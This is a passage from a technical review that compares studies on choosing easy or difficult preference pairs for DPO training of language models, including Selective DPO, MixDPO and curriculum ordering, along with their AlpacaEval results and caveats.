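Deng and colleagues also report that training on high-margin pairs sometimes led to repeated or meaningless text when $\beta$ was lowered to 0.01, which lets the model drift further from the reference model. Win rates dropped by more than 10 points, and the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell sharply. Likelihood displacement can therefore also occur with pairs that have large quality gaps.

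They suggest that preference learning differs from representation learning because models benefit most from explicit, well-defined preferences. But Qi and colleagues' reward models did benefit from hard pairs, so whether such pairs help may depend on whether a model is trained to rank responses or to write them.

### Removing pairs that are too difficult

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) define a difficult pair as one on which a model still has a high loss after training on other pairs from the same dataset. They split the dataset in half at random, train a copy of the model with DPO on each half and calculate each copy's loss on the other half. They repeat this with two more random splits and average the three losses for each pair.

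This validation loss can substitute for the number of training steps a model needs to reliably separate a held-out pair, and it takes less compute to measure. The two measures had a correlation of about 0.93. Pairs also ranked similarly by difficulty across four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, with different training data and random seeds, so difficulty is not just due to chance in one training run.

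Gao and colleagues then trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on two datasets, and all four did better without the difficult pairs. Their method, Selective DPO, keeps the easiest half of UltraFeedback. Compared with DPO on all the pairs, it raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama-3-8B.

These improvements may be somewhat overstated. Gao and colleagues chose the 50% cut-off using results on the same AlpacaEval 2 prompts, although with a reward model as the judge. They also acknowledge that their method favours longer responses. Pang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to judge a Llama-3-8B model trained with this method, and its raw win rate was 30.4%, against 16.8% for DPO. After correction for length, its win rate was 8.9%, slightly below DPO's 9.4%.

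Selecting easy pairs also hurt performance outside chat. Mistral-7B scored 30.4% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, after ordinary DPO but 14.5% after Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues say this happened because discarding the difficult half removed much of the mathematics from the training data, and because the model often gave correct answers in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%.

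Gao and colleagues argue that difficult pairs are harmful because they exceed the model's capacity, not because their labels are wrong. To test this, they flipped the labels of the most difficult 40% of pairs, and the model did no better. But flipping would have helped only if more than half of these labels were wrong, so the test doesn't rule out a smaller share of wrong labels. They also flipped just the labels that a reward model contradicted, which raised the win rate by less than 1 point. This is better evidence for their view, though it depends on the reward model's accuracy.

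The strongest evidence for the capacity explanation comes from comparing models of different sizes. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models on growing shares of a 7,000-pair dataset, starting with the easiest pairs. The 3-billion-parameter model did best with the easiest 64% of pairs, and the 14-billion-parameter model with the easiest 81%. If wrong labels were the only problem, the best share would probably be the same for both. But larger models may also cope better with wrong labels, and the percentages are estimates from a curve fitted to ten runs for each model.

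### Training difficult pairs with a different loss

Pang and colleagues call a pair difficult if the judge scores for its two responses are close. Their method, MixDPO, first applies DPO to the easy pairs and then SFT to the difficult ones. With Llama-3-8B, MixDPO achieved a length-controlled win rate of 14.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 9.4% for ordinary DPO. But it did worse than DPO on Arena-Hard, scoring 16.6% compared with 20.4%.

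They found that SFT should be used for only a small part of the data. The length-controlled win rate was 14.4% when they used SFT for pairs with a gap below 0.5, and 6.5% with a threshold of 1. With a threshold of 1.5 it was 3.8%, no better than the model before preference training. SFT on all the chosen responses gave 0.3%. The chosen responses in UltraFeedback were evidently poor examples to imitate, so it is surprising that imitating some of them helped.

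One possible reason is that the SFT stage, as Pang and colleagues note, counteracts DPO's tendency to produce long answers. If that is the reason, the last stage might work with chosen responses from any pairs, difficult or not. In an experiment designed to test robustness to errors in the scores, they sorted the pairs from easy to difficult and swapped the last tenth with the tenth before it, so that the most difficult pairs went through DPO and slightly easier ones through SFT. The length-controlled win rate fell from 14.4% to 8.7%, so a final stage of SFT on the slightly easier pairs was not enough. But the experiment doesn't show whether the drop came from using DPO on the most difficult pairs or from no longer imitating their chosen responses.

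They also trained models with DPO on 2,000 pairs in which both responses had the same score. Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate fell by about 1 point, and Mistral-7B's rose by 1 to 2 points. These changes are small, as expected for pairs with no quality gap, and they were similar whether both responses were good or both were bad.

### Whether the studies disagree

| Study | Measure of difficulty | Source of the measure | Pairs used | Change in length-controlled win rate compared with DPO on all pairs |
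|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Low implicit-reward gap | A model that others had trained | Most difficult 10% | 0 to +2.4 points |
| Deng and colleagues | Low margin on either of two measures | A small model trained on part of the dataset, and a reward model | Clearest 10% | +0.2 to +8.0 |
| Gao and colleagues | High validation loss | Copies of the model, trained on half the dataset | Easiest 50% | +6.7 and +12.0 |
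| Pang and colleagues | Small gap in scores | The dataset's judge model | All, with SFT for the most difficult | +1.1 to +9.9 |

In theory, Qi and colleagues and Gao and colleagues select opposite pairs. Validation loss is the DPO loss on a held-out pair, so it rises as the implicit-reward gap falls. If the same model calculated both, ranking pairs from highest to lowest loss would give the same order as ranking them from smallest to largest gap, and Gao and colleagues would discard every pair that Qi and colleagues keep.

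The two measures rely on different models, though, which may explain much of the conflict. Gao and colleagues and Deng and colleagues trained their selectors on the dataset they were filtering. A negative gap under such a selector means that the label contradicts the pattern in the rest of the data, which is a good reason to suspect it. Qi and colleagues used a selector whose preferences came from outside the dataset. When it disagrees with a label, the label may be wrong, or the selector may simply reflect different preferences from the annotators'. In the second case, the pairs with the lowest gaps would include many that are correctly labeled. Deng and colleagues found almost no correlation between their own two margins, which shows how far two reasonable measures can diverge.

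Qi and colleagues also tried two other selectors and got similar results, but those were ready-made models too. Repeating their experiment with a selector trained on part of the dataset would test this explanation directly.

The studies also select different fractions of their data. The 2,000 most negative pairs in the experiments by Deng and colleagues were only 2–3% of each dataset, and Qi and colleagues found that their method failed on SHP when they narrowed the selection to 5%. It may be that the most extreme pairs are harmful and the next few percent are useful.

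Qi and colleagues report that Gao and colleagues' method did worse than their own, but the comparison is inconclusive. They describe the method as selecting for large policy margins and low reward-model uncertainty, which is not how Gao and colleagues define it. They also limited it to 10% of the data instead of 50%.

None of the four studies tests the equivalent of FaceNet's semi-hard rule, which would keep pairs with a small positive gap and exclude those with a negative one. Qi and colleagues select the pairs with the most negative gaps first, and Deng and colleagues' middle group mixes small positive and small negative margins. That group did worse than random pairs, but the pairs with negative margins may be responsible.

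All four measures also concern quality, or a model's estimate of it, rather than similarity. Pang and colleagues found that the score gap correlates negatively with the distance between the two responses' embeddings. They call this counterintuitive and attribute it to the embedding model. The correlation is less surprising if quality and similarity are separate properties. Using embedding distance to decide which pairs get SFT lowered the length-controlled win rate from 14.4% to 8.8%.

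They also tried removing the pairs with the highest CHES scores, the similarity measure that predicted displacement for Razin and colleagues. Training on all of UltraFeedback gave a win rate of 9.4%, compared with 8.1% when they kept 90% of the data and 6.2% when they kept 50%. Filtering by CHES score had prevented harm in training on refusals, but it did not help with general chat, where displacement is often harmless.

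Deng and colleagues also used a related measure, based on how much easier each response is to predict once the model has seen the prompt, and selected pairs whose two responses scored about the same. In their four comparisons with Llama-3-8B, these pairs did better than random ones three times and slightly worse once, but never as well as the clearest pairs.

### Ordering pairs from easy to hard

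A developer can train on difficult pairs last instead of removing them. This is an example of curriculum learning, which Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2009 by analogy with how people learn. FaceNet's rule has a similar effect without a fixed order, because the negatives that count as semi-hard get closer to the anchor as the network improves.

Gao and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found mixed results for preference training. Kim and Lee (2024) sorted pairs by prompt length and by attention scores and saw no clear benefit. Pattnaik and colleagues (2024) reported an improvement, but they also used several pairs per prompt and updated the reference model during training.

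In Gao and colleagues' experiments, models trained on pairs sorted from easy to difficult improved during the easy pairs and got worse during the difficult ones. Neither lowering the learning rate nor mixing random pairs into each batch prevented the decline. Training on only the easy pairs worked about as well in random order as in sorted order, so leaving out the difficult pairs mattered more than the order of the rest.

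Pang and colleagues found that sorting by score gap improved on random order, even with DPO throughout. Part of this may be due to their cosine schedule, which gradually shrinks the learning rate to nearly zero. If one such schedule covers the whole run, the second half of the data accounts for 18% of the learning rate summed over all steps, and the last tenth for less than 0.2%. Sorting from easy to hard puts the most difficult pairs last, so it then has much the same effect as removing them. To separate the effect of order from that of the learning rate, a researcher could hold the learning rate constant, or train on the same pairs from hard to easy.
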